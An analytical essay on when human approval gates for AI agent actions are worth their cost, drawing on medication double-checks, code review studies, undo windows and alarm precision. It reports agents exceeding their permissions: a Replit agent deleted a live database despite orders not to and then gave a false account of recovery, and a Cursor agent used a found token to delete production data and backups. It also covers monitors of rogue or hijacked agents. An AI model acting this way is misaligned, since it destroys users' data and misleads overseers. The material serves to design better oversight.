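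In Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who worked with a partner and expected only the team's result to count found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. Partners who expected feedback on their own performance worked about as hard as people working alone, and together they did better than one person.

The other checker in these experiments was a person, whereas at a redundant gate it is code, so the results don't show how much a reviewer relaxes after an automated test has passed. But they suggest that a second check is more useful when the person making it is held accountable for their own misses, and an approval log that records only who clicked "allow" gives reviewers little feedback about those misses.

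### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before the first nurse gives it to the patient. Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara (2012), in *Double checking the administration of medicines*, found only one randomised trial of this practice in a working hospital. The trial, published in 1992, ran for 46 weeks on three wards of an Australian geriatric unit. Two wards switched between one nurse and two, and the third used two throughout. The error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 medicines with one nurse and 2.12 with two.

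Using one nurse instead of two saved 17.1 hours of nursing time per 1,000 medicines. Double-checking prevented 0.86 errors per 1,000, so preventing one error took about 20 hours. The benefit to patients was unclear. In a later systematic review, Koyama and colleagues (2020) cited estimates that only 1% to 4% of administration errors cause actual harm. If double-checking stops harmful and harmless errors equally well, preventing one harmful error would take 500 to 2,000 hours. That could still be worthwhile for a drug that kills at the wrong dose, but it is hard to defend for a low-risk drug such as a mild laxative.

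Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence that double-checking reduces errors compared with single-checking. Even the 1992 trial relied partly on voluntary incident reports, and errors fell on all three wards during the trial, perhaps because the nurses knew they were being studied. The better studies had conflicting results. In a Finnish hospital, double-checking was associated with less than half the odds of an error. In a simulation with planted errors, 33% of the double-checking group noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9% of the single-checking group, but the sample was too small to rule out chance and the two groups handled different drugs.

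When a second nurse checks a medication dose, the check can be independent or primed. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by saying "that's five millilitres, isn't it?" For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses made a primed check on 92.5% of those and an independent check on 1%.

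Double-checking that the hospital required had no significant link with errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower, but the data were compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes. Where double-checking was optional, nurses chose it for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Nurses may have asked for help when they had a real doubt, or those who asked may have been more careful in general.

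These results are much stronger evidence against primed checks than against independent ones, since only 36 of the required checks were independent. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organisation, had already argued in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that the lack of good studies was no reason to abandon independent checks used judiciously.

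Most approval prompts are primed checks, because the reviewer sees the agent's answer before forming a view. An accounts clerk's check is more independent if the clerk reads the amount due from the invoice before seeing the agent's figure. This takes longer, so it makes sense only for payments where a mistake would be expensive.

People sometimes skip a required second check or do it superficially. Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018), in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, surveyed 274 nurses in Switzerland. Although 92% thought double-checking was worth the resources, 45% said two people sometimes make the same mistake during a check, and 28% said the check was often superficial. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip the check and how hospitals try to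 prevent this. In the observational studies they cite, nurses did between about 50% and almost 100% of required checks. Common reasons for skipping one were interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk was low. Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring independent checks in higher-risk situations and providing enough staff to do them.

An Italian survey seems to contradict this advice, but its results don't fit a simple link between more checking and fewer errors. Massenzi, Parladori and colleagues (2026), in *Medical error in neonatal units*, received answers from 89 units that care for newborn babies. Units where a second nurse checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs, such as insulin, had six times the odds of reporting five or more errors a year, compared with units that checked every drug. If more checking explained this difference, units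 with no checks should have done worst, but they did not differ significantly from the units that checked every drug.

A better explanation is that some units report more of their errors. Units with electronic reporting systems had nearly five times the odds of being in the high-error group, and units in northern Italy had more than 14 times the odds of those in the south and islands. The survey also relied on each unit's own estimate of its errors. For both reasons, it is weak evidence against limiting checks to dangerous drugs.

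Machado, Henrique and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, reported that staff at a Brazilian hospital missed doses on 11 of 260 double-checked prescriptions (4%) and 27 of 192 others (14%). But the study counted both checks and missed doses from written records, so nurses who kept better records would appear to check more and miss fewer doses.

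### When the person checks something else

Software can pass every test and still be wrong, because the tests themselves may be wrong. Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders over $50 after discounts. A coding agent misreads the request and applies the threshold before discounts in both the program and its test, so the test passes. A manager who knows what the shop promised could spot the mistake at once. The manager's review isn't redundant, because it checks the program against the actual rule, while the test only checks it against the agent's reading of the rule.

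Mistakes in tests may be common. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined 105 occasions on which Claude wrote code for a project written entirely by AI. Fifteen introduced errors, all of which were corrected before the code was saved to the project's history. Eight errors were in the tests and four in the program, and in the other three cases Claude had failed to update the tests after a correct change. The numbers are small and come from one project, but they are a good reason not to treat a passed test as proof that the code is correct.

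Asking a person to review the tests may not be enough. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) found that reviewers on GitHub paid more attention to superficial improvements in test code, and less to finding defects, than reviewers on Gerrit, which requires a review before a change is committed. Instead of 200 lines of test code, the manager in the example needs to see the delivery rule in plain words next to the shop's terms.

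Careful human review can catch many problems that tests miss. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers of established open-source projects to review 296 patches written by AI. The patches had all passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The maintainers knew this, but not whether a person or an AI had written the patches. METR estimated that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after adjusting for inconsistency in their decisions. Some patches had poor style, while others broke other code or failed to fix the problem.

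The maintainers also turned down 32% of a sample of human patches that the projects had accepted, so some of their rejections of AI patches were probably matters of taste. The share may be quite different for current models in ordinary use, because the newest model that METR tested dates from 2025 and the agents could not respond to comments. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper that argues that human review of AI-written code provides no genuine assurance. The paper's observation that reviewers often approve code because the tests pass is more convincing. METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus for good reviews, an incentive that a developer with a queue of 40 approvals does not have.

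Everyday rejections are weaker evidence of what reviewers catch. Abujadallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* that projects had rejected 46% of 3,225 fixes proposed by coding agents. According to *VeeReview* (2026), which summarises their analysis of 306 of these rejections, failing automated checks accounted for only 6.9%. Reviewers did not necessarily find faults in the other 93%, since the most common reason, at 17.3%, was that the pull request had gone inactive. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found no clear reviewer feedback in 67.9% of 654 rejected pull requests.

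A team can measure redundancy directly by switching off one check at a time. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) did this with 65 defects planted in scientific software. The coded checks and a reviewer, in this case another AI model, together stopped 64 of them. With any one coded check switched off, the reviewer caught everything that check had been stopping, so each check was individually redundant on these defects. The reviewer was not redundant, because most of the defects got through without it. A human reviewer might do better or worse, and the result depends on which defects the researchers chose to plant.

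A simpler test before building a gate is whether the designer can name a fault that the reviewer would catch and the code would miss. The $500 cap has no such fault, so the designer can remove its gate. For the delivery charge, the fault is a test that contradicts the shop's terms, so the approval prompt should show the reviewer the test and the terms. Code can probably find a duplicate payment with less effort than a person can.

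The fault also has to be one that the reviewer can see from the prompt and that happens often enough, or does enough harm, to justify the reviews. It may take a long time to establish this from the approval log. If a gate makes one extra catch per 905 reviews on average, there is more than a one-in-three chance that the first 905 reviews will contain no extra catch. Planting 20 faulty actions that pass the automated checks would give a rough estimate of s′ much sooner.

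## Reversible actions and what it takes to undo them

The rule for gates treats L, the loss if a wrong action runs, as final, but often somebody finds the mistake and reverses it. How much this reduces the loss depends on whether any operation reverses the action, how much effort or money that operation takes, how long it stays available (the undo window) and whether anyone notices the fault in time. Three of these factors can be favorable while the fourth is not. For example, a team that keeps hourly database backups for a week can easily repair damage it finds the same day, but the backups are useless for damage it finds a month later.

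### Four ways to recover from a mistake

An exact undo puts everything back as it was. Reverting the latest commit (a saved set of changes) in the version control system Git, for example, returns the files to their earlier text. Restoring a backup also returns a system to an earlier state, but it removes everything people have added since. Compensation leaves the mistake in place and makes up for it. A refund returns a customer's money, for example, but not the fee the bank charged when the mistaken payment emptied the account. Containment limits the damage in advance but doesn't reverse it. For example, giving an agent access only to a test database prevents it from destroying real data.

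Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the actions of AI agents into five classes, from R0 for read-only actions to R4 for effects that nobody can reverse, such as disclosure. Exact restoration, in their account, requires that a full record of the earlier state exists, that the user can write it back without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the changed version. An audit log can meet only the first requirement.

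They also tested common recovery methods. Restoring a saved copy of a text file brought back the original text but erased whatever a colleague had written after the agent's edit. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with both sets of changes, preserved the colleague's work when it was in a separate paragraph and left overlapping edits for a person to sort out. In Git, the documented way to undo a commit did not restore a merge that had been in progress. These tests show that actions described as reversible can usually be undone only under certain conditions. They don't show how often recovery fails in practice, because they were small, used made-up files and were chosen to probe particular claims.

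### What undo does to the expected loss

Let d be the chance that someone notices the fault inside the undo window, and U the cost of undoing it, including any damage done before then. A wrong action costs U with probability d and L with probability 1 − d, so the expected loss from a wrong action is:

d·U + (1 − d)·L

This replaces L in the rule. With a reviewer who never blocks a right action, the gate pays when:

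p·s·[d·U + (1 − d)·L] > c

Suppose an agent reorganises a sales spreadsheet and makes an error 4% of the time. Rebuilding the sheet by hand would cost $400, but the program keeps old versions for 30 days, and restoring one takes $2 of somebody's time. An analyst uses the sheet every morning and would notice 98% of errors within the 30 days. The expected loss from an error is 0.98 × $2 + 0.02 × $400, or about $10. A $1 review that catches half of all errors would therefore save an average of about 20 cents per reorganisation. Without the old versions, it would save $8, so the review is worth its cost only when the sheet can't be restored.

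Undo helps much less when faults stay hidden. Suppose another agent merges duplicate customer records in nightly batches, and 2% of batches wrongly join two different people. An uncorrected error costs $5,000 in misdirected invoices and lost customers. The company keeps backups for 30 days, and a repair from backup costs $200. But the mistake is usually noticed only when one of the two customers next places an order, so d, the chance of catching it while the backup still exists, is just 10%. The expected loss from a wrong batch is therefore $4,520. A $5 review that catches half of the faults would prevent about $45 of expected loss per batch.

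The company could also try to raise d. The gate on merges is worth its cost only while d is below about 94%. If a morning report listed merged customers with different birth dates, and staff found 95% of wrong merges that way, a review would prevent only $4.40 in losses, less than it costs.

Both calculations assume that the reviewer is equally good at catching obvious and hidden faults. That is optimistic, because a fault that nobody notices for months is probably also hard to see on an approval prompt. If the reviewer catches half of the wrong merges that would have surfaced within 30 days but only 5% of the others, the review prevents $4.70 in losses per batch, slightly less than the review costs. The gate is then worthwhile only if the prompt shows something that exposes a wrong merge, such as the two birth dates side by side.

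Whether an undo window is long enough depends on when people check the agent's work. If an agent deletes a folder at six on Friday evening, a 48-hour window closes on Sunday evening, before anyone is back at work.

### The argument for acting first

Interface designers have long preferred undo to confirmation. Aza Raskin argued in *Never Use a Warning When You Mean Undo* (2007) that people who repeatedly see the same warning learn to click through it by habit. By the time they realise that a deletion was a mistake, they have already confirmed it. Undo lets them reverse the deletion after they have seen the result.

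GoEx, a research system from the University of California, Berkeley, applied this idea to AI agents in 2024. Its developers, Patil, Zhang and colleagues, argued that people can judge the result of an action more easily than the code that would produce it. GoEx therefore let actions run and had the user judge the results afterwards. It could reverse many actions, and for those it could not reverse, it limited what the action could affect.

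The analogy with ordinary software is weaker here because people who delete the wrong paragraph in a word processor are looking at the page when it happens, while an agent may work for hours in folders that the user never opens. This usually makes d lower for agents.

The case for acting first depends on four premises: someone can undo the action, someone will notice a mistake, no third party is affected in the meantime, and undoing occasional mistakes is less of a burden than asking about every action.

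Undoing an action may depend on copies the user has never thought about. Deleting a Git branch (a separate line of work) is harmless if the server holds a copy. If the only copy was on one laptop, Git normally keeps the lost commits there for some weeks, but the developer has to know how to find them. Changes the developer never committed lack that protection. Before the agent deletes a branch, a program can check whether the server has a copy, so a person needs to decide only when it doesn't.

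Mistakes vary just as much in how easily people notice them. Customers will report a crashed website within minutes, but people may not notice that an agent dropped one supplier from a list of 4,000.

Messages are hard to undo mainly because they involve third parties. An email program can hold each message for 30 seconds so that the sender can cancel it. Once somebody has read it, a correction is only compensation, because the reader may already have acted on, for example, a wrong price. Disclosed data is even harder to undo, because the owner of a leaked password can change it but can't take back files that a stranger copied in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put deliberate disclosure to outsiders in class R4 even when the agent can delete the message afterwards. Irreversibility alone doesn't justify a gate, since a message about a finished build is irreversible but hardly worth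 reviewing.

A mistake is usually easiest to undo right after it happens. If an agent uses last year's exchange rate in a draft budget, correcting it takes a minute on the first day, but once ten departments have based their own plans on the draft, it means reopening all ten plans.

Small reversible changes can also add up to something hard to undo. An agent might make 200 changes in a day, each reversible on its own. If the twelfth was wrong and 60 later changes depend on it, restoring the morning's version would throw away a day of mostly good work. A gate that assesses one action at a time will not detect this problem. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend nested limits, such as sandboxes and budget caps, for actions that are safe individually but dangerous together. Regular checkpoints also help by reducing how much good work a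 restoration destroys.

It is unclear how many actions meet all four premises. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible suggests that most meet the first. But of the 536 agent tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry, 203 change something, and 115 of those are in class R4. The two figures are compatible because Anthropic's covers calls and the registry's covers tools, and agents may edit files thousands of times for every email they send. Both figures rely on AI-assisted judgements.

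### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, an AI agent deleted the live database of SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. The agent belonged to Replit, a platform where people build apps by describing them to an AI. SaaStr said the database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. SaaStr had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to change anything, but no software enforced the instruction. The app also used the same database for development and live customer data, so the agent could delete real records while working on the code.

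The agent then wrongly told SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, that recovery was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. In a post of 18 July reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes, as The Stack noted, and Replit (2025) had announced checkpoint previews and a "time travel" feature two months earlier. SaaStr writes that the agent lied, but a wrong guess would look much the same, and by SaaStr's account the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups.

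Lemkin noticed the deletion quickly and it could be undone, but he nearly lost the data because he was relying on the agent to tell him how to recover it. Neon, which supplied the databases for Replit apps, typically kept their history for up to seven days, so a user who believed the agent for longer than that might have lost the data permanently. The value of d should therefore count only faults that somebody both notices and knows how to reverse. That knowledge should come from documentation or a tested procedure, not from the agent that made the mistake.

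An enforced gate on commands that delete live data would probably have prevented the loss with few interruptions, since such commands are rare. A gate on every edit would have interrupted more than 100 hours of work, and the command that deleted the data would have been one of a great many requests. Replit chose containment, and its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan (Fortune, 2025). Wang and colleagues also trace the incident to a configuration that gave the agent write access to live data during a development task.

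Replit now offers seven days of history for live databases on one plan and 28 days on others, according to its *Data recovery* page. Restoring the database does not restore the app's code, so a user who wants both from the same moment has to roll back each separately, and U should include that extra work.

The second deletion, in April 2026, included the backups. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage their bookings. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Crane, describes how an agent in the coding tool Cursor ran into a problem with its login details while working in a test environment. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the newest other copy PocketOS could use was three months old.

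This loss also turned out to be recoverable. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The company keeps separate offsite copies for disasters, and it recovered the database. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Meanwhile, customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. U was high because fully restoring the data later couldn't give back that day.

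Deleting the same volume through Railway's website would have left 48 hours to reverse it, but the agent used an older API that deleted it immediately. Whether the deletion could be reversed depended on which route the agent took, so a guard that labelled every "delete volume" action as reversible would have been wrong in this case.

Crane wanted a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Railway instead extended the 48-hour delay to the older interface and the backups. The delay lets automated scripts, which have no person to ask, keep working, and it gives the owner time to see what has stopped working. But it doesn't protect a volume that nobody misses until the following month, whereas an owner asked to confirm the deletion of live data would probably have refused. Companies delete live databases so rarely that they could reasonably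 require both the confirmation and the delay.

### The value of keeping an option open

Railway's delay is useful because information arrives during it. Two economics papers set out the general principle in 1974, for decisions such as whether to clear a forest. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* showed that an irreversible choice has a hidden drawback when the decision-maker expects to learn more later, because it removes the option of acting on the new information. The extra value of keeping the choice open is called option value, and it exists even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* showed that replacing the uncertain outcomes with their average makes the irreversible choice look better than it is.

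Suppose an agent proposes to delete old server logs, which would save $1,000 in storage. There is a 5% chance that a customer will sue and the company will need the logs, at a cost of $15,000 if they are gone. Deleting them now therefore has an expected benefit of $1,000 − $750 = $250. The deadline for the lawsuit is a month away, and keeping the logs until then costs $50. If the company waits and no lawsuit comes, it can still save $950, so the expected benefit of waiting is 95% × $950 = $902.50. Waiting is the best choice, but a company that compares only deleting now with never deleting would overlook it.

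The cost rule has the same limitation if a team compares only running an action now with reviewing it now. For an irreversible action, the team should also consider postponing it or replacing it with a reversible one, such as moving the logs to cheaper storage instead of deleting them.

However, an approval gate adds option value only if someone could learn something before the agent acts that could change the decision. A reviewer who answers within a minute and knows no more than the agent adds none. Waiting can also close off options. If an agent needs approval to renew a web address that expires at midnight, the company may lose the address while the request sits in a queue.

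### How systems judge whether an action is reversible

Microsoft's research prototype Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code, uses fixed labels and a model's judgement to determine which actions need the user's approval. The developer marks each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic-UI*). Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the user has to approve it. Scrolling is never irreversible, so it runs at once. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a language model decides whether to ask for approval of each click.

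The model's instructions require human approval if undoing an action would take complex steps, or if the action could affect safety, privacy or other people. The model must also "err on the side of caution and require human approval" when unsure.

This rule is sensible when the worst outcome is expensive. If there is a 5% chance that a button places an unwanted $300 order, the expected loss is $15, which easily justifies a question. But the model may be equally unsure whether a button applies a search filter or clears it, where a wrong guess wastes only a few seconds. The rule requires a question in both cases. It would over-escalate less if it told the model to ask only when it is unsure and the worst plausible result would be serious. The examples in the instructions add some doubt, because they require approval for writing code that creates files the user hasn't approved, but not for writing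 harmless code or creating files. A cautious default is easier to defend for a prototype that browses unfamiliar websites, where a misleading page could lead the model to treat a purchase as harmless.

Tool makers can also supply the labels. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets makers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi compared these marks with their own registry for 481 tools, and the resulting classes differed for 118. If a system required approval for class R2 and above, using the marks instead of the registry would remove the approval step for 20 tools and add it for 41 others.

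The registry may be wrong, though. When Sufi reviewed 148 of its labels, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 of the resulting ratings matched the registry, and 67 were stricter. Part of the disagreement was over whether outsiders might see a change and who could reverse it. Both depend on the workplace, so a general registry can offer only a starting point.

Better labels did not reduce the number of prompts either. Waghmare and Sufi applied their guard to recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs. It would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes. In recordings of attacks, the guard stopped the relevant action in all 29 cases that the researchers could trace, while the simple rule stopped it in 18. But the guard asks about every action that isn't exactly reversible, however small the possible loss, so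 a system must also take the size of the loss into account to remove needless prompts.

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* takes both into account by recommending that low-risk, reversible actions run freely, medium-risk actions run with a notice to the operator, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. The middle tier suits actions that are easy to undo but whose faults might go unnoticed, because the notice can raise d without delaying the work.

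*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tries to calculate reversibility. Before an agent changes anything, POLAR searches a hand-written list of tools for a sequence of steps that would reverse the change. It scores each step between 0 and 1. An exact inverse can score up to 1, compensation scores less because of costs such as a cancellation fee, and an irreversible step scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80. This prevents one irreversible action from being masked by many harmless ones, but it ignores accumulated costs, so fifty steps with a small fee each score the same as one.

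In simulated customer service, POLAR improved the average task score in only eight of 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of the weaker models did better at airline bookings with it. The two strongest did worse there, and their retail scores fell by roughly half, from 0.46 to 0.21 and from 0.38 to 0.17. The scores measure only completed tasks, so POLAR may have prevented some harmful mistakes that they don't reflect. Still, much of a service agent's job consists of actions that nobody can fully reverse, so blocking them all causes a large loss. In the cost rule, G is the loss from each right action blocked.

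Other researchers make more actions reversible instead of judging which ones already are. Waypoint, a Columbia University tool described by DAPLab (2026), saves an agent's files, running programs and command-line session together, so the agent can try one repair, return to the saved point and try another. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's working context along with its environment, but keeps a memory of the failed attempt so the agent can avoid repeating it. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) lets the agent itself request a return to an earlier state if it gives a reason. In such systems, a gate on an ordinary file edit prevents very little harm because the edit can be undone.

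*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a system can always roll back an agent's context, but only some of the changes the agent has made elsewhere. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories over long periods, found that rollback was the rarest of the capabilities it examined, and that reversing external effects such as payments was rarer still. An agent restored to a checkpoint from before it sent an invoice may therefore have no record of the invoice and send it again.

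Before teams remove a gate because an action can be undone, they can test the undo path. They can have an agent make a known bad change to a copy of the system, ask an employee who didn't plan the test to find and reverse it, and record how long each step takes. The agent should have the same access rights in the test as in live work, so that the team can see whether it could also delete the backup.

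## Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

In the cost rule, p is the chance that an action is wrong once the trigger has fired. This chance can be very small even if the trigger catches nearly every harmful action, because an agent usually takes far more harmless actions than harmful ones.

### The threshold and the signal

A trigger scores each action, using a model or a list of rules, and fires when the score reaches a threshold. Suppose a trigger scores shell commands from 0 to 100 by how destructive they look. Deleting a temporary folder and deleting the only copy of a contract might both score 60, so any threshold would stop both commands or neither. A threshold of 50 stops both, which produces one false alarm and one correct one. A threshold of 70 avoids the false alarm but allows the contract to be deleted.

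A better signal can separate harmful actions from harmless ones. If the trigger also checks whether another copy exists, the contract's score rises and the temporary folder's falls. On *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rogue agents, a detector based on fixed patterns caught 86% of rogue runs but also fired on 78% of harmless ones. A language model acting as judge caught 95.4% and fired on only 5.6%.

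### One real alarm in 29

Suppose one in every 500 of an agent's actions is harmful (the base rate). The trigger catches 90% of the harmful actions (a 10% miss rate) and fires on 5% of the harmless ones (the false alarm rate). Its precision is the share of its alarms that concern a harmful action. The table shows the trigger's results over 10,000 actions, first at this base rate and then at one in 20.

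| | 1 in 500 harmful | 1 in 20 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught | 18 | 450 |
| Harmful actions missed | 2 | 50 |
| False alarms | 499 | 475 |
| Harmless actions let through | 9,481 | 9,025 |
| All alarms | 517 | 925 |
| Precision | 3.5% | 48.6% |

Only about one alarm in 29 is real at the lower base rate, compared with almost half at the higher one. The share rises because there are 25 times as many harmful actions to catch. The trigger is equally good in both cases, and the number of false alarms hardly changes.

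If h is the base rate, t the share of harmful actions that the trigger catches and a the false alarm rate, then:

precision = h·t / (h·t + (1 − h)·a)

Overlooking h is called the base-rate fallacy. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), Axelsson formalised the problem for computer security about two decades ago, and it remains a main cause of alert fatigue.

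When harm is rare, reducing false alarms raises precision much more than reducing misses does. A trigger that caught all 20 harmful actions would still have a precision of only 3.9%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% instead would raise precision to 27%. For at least half the alarms to be real, the trigger could fire on no more than 0.18% of harmless actions.

Precision is the p in the cost rule. Suppose a review costs $1 and the reviewer stops half of the harmful actions without blocking any good ones. If one alarm in 29 is real, reviewing an alarm pays for itself when a harmful action would lose more than $57. At the higher base rate, the threshold is about $4. Without a trigger, only one reviewed action in 500 would be harmful, so reviewing every action would pay for itself only above $1,000. A trigger can therefore be worth having even if 28 of every 29 alarms are false.

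Wrong refusals also add up when most alarms are false. If the reviewer blocks 5% of the harmless actions, they block 25 harmless actions for every nine harmful ones they stop. If each wrong refusal costs $10, the break-even loss rises from $57 to $85.

Tests of agent monitors often hide this problem because harm is common in the test data. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples in the evaluations they audited. They calculated how their own detectors would perform if attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions. One detector would give a hijacked session a higher score than a harmless one about 88% of the time, but it would still raise 12.2 false alarms for every true one, a precision of 7.6%.

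The same detector's precision also depended on the type of harmless session. It was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all deliberately difficult. The sessions were synthetic, and the detector scored them after they had finished, so a live gate could do better or worse.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a similar drop. Precision was 97% to 99% in tests where 87% of the runs had failed. A detector that catches 63% of failures and flags 10% of successful runs would have a precision of 25% if one run in 20 failed and 6% if one in 100 did.

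*StepShield*'s language-model judge had a precision of 60% when 8.1% of runs were rogue. If only one run in 500 were rogue and the judge's error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall to about 3%. The pattern detector's precision was 8.9%, barely higher than the 8.1% expected from picking runs at random.

### Where false alarms come from

Keyword rules match text regardless of its purpose. A rule that matches "delete" will fire on a command that searches a manual for that word. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a paper on rules for detecting network intrusions, cites research that attributes a great deal of unnecessary work to unspecific rules. Other triggers fire at the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert that reminds doctors to verify a new patient's home medications, but also fires when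 a doctor opens the form before the pharmacist has finished with it.

Models that score risk can raise false alarms because they are too cautious or because the material they score is unlike their training data. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that screens an agent's actions before they run. On its strictest setting, it blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. A second-stage evaluator blocked four of them because it lacked the context to interpret the commands. The other 14 were blocked by a classifier trained to detect malicious text, not agent actions. It gave each of them the maximum score, so raising the threshold would not have helped.

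The default setting, which sent such actions for a closer look instead, blocked none of the 50. But 50 actions are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 5%, the rate used in the one-in-29 example.

A system that raises an alarm when any one of its triggers fires accumulates false alarms from all of them. If four independent triggers each fire on 5% of harmless actions, at least one will fire on 18.5% of them. If one action in 500 were harmful, only one alarm in 94 would be real, even if the triggers together caught every harmful action. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows that when a system instead requires several attributes to match before it flags a person, adding attributes reduces false alarms quickly but eventually makes the system miss more of its real targets.

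A weighted score can avoid some of this trade-off. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) combined the severity of security alerts with how many occurred close together, how varied and rare they were, and whether they came at regular intervals. Averaged over eight datasets, the combined score ranked a real alert above a false one 92% of the time, compared with 72% for severity alone. Four of the five networks behind the data were testbeds, so the gain in ordinary companies is less certain.

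Teams also change triggers after an incident and then forget about them. Suppose an agent emails the wrong customer and the team starts requiring review of every email. If a later update makes the agent look up addresses reliably, the base rate of misaddressed emails falls, but the gate stays unless somebody thinks to remove it.

Neglected triggers can miss too much as well as fire too often. The best evidence of this neglect comes from changes that make triggers fire less. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of security rules. When a rule fires too often, SigmaHQ's maintainers add an exclusion, which stops it from firing in a particular circumstance. They added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 87% were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long when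 the rule was the only one covering a type of attack.

Finally, precision depends on who decides what counts as harmful. The annotators for *PreAct-Bench* (2026) agreed only moderately about which agent runs were harmful. If two reviewers disagree about 2% of actions, a trigger that catches nearly everything either of them considers harmful cannot have a false alarm rate as low as 0.18% by both of their standards.

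### Drug alerts and security alarms

For decades, hospitals have used software to warn doctors about risky prescriptions, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts. Doctors overrode a pooled average of 79.8% of alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

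An overridden alert is not necessarily a false one. A doctor may keep both drugs but order a heart test because of the warning, as *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out. Researchers therefore ask pharmacists or doctors to check patients' records and judge whether each override was appropriate. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of overrides, many of which included such judgements:

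| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63.4–100% |
| Drug dose | 43.9–88.8% |
| Kidney function | 27–87.5% |
| Older patients | 14.3–57% |
| Drug interaction | 0–95% |

Judges within the same study usually agreed closely, so the wide ranges probably reflect differences between hospitals, alerts and criteria. O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similar spread, from 3.2% to over 90% of overrides judged inappropriate. Doctors do dismiss some alerts that matter. In the review by Poly and colleagues, all five studies that looked for harm found more adverse drug effects after inappropriate overrides.

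*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, one of the larger studies, covered 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in primary care clinics that had already screened out many unimportant ones. Doctors accepted 40% of the alerts and overrode the rest. The researchers reviewed a sample of 496 overrides and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. If that sample were typical, about 41% of all alerts would have been needless, far fewer than in the one-in-29 example. This is a rough estimate because the sample came from the doctors who overrode alerts most often.

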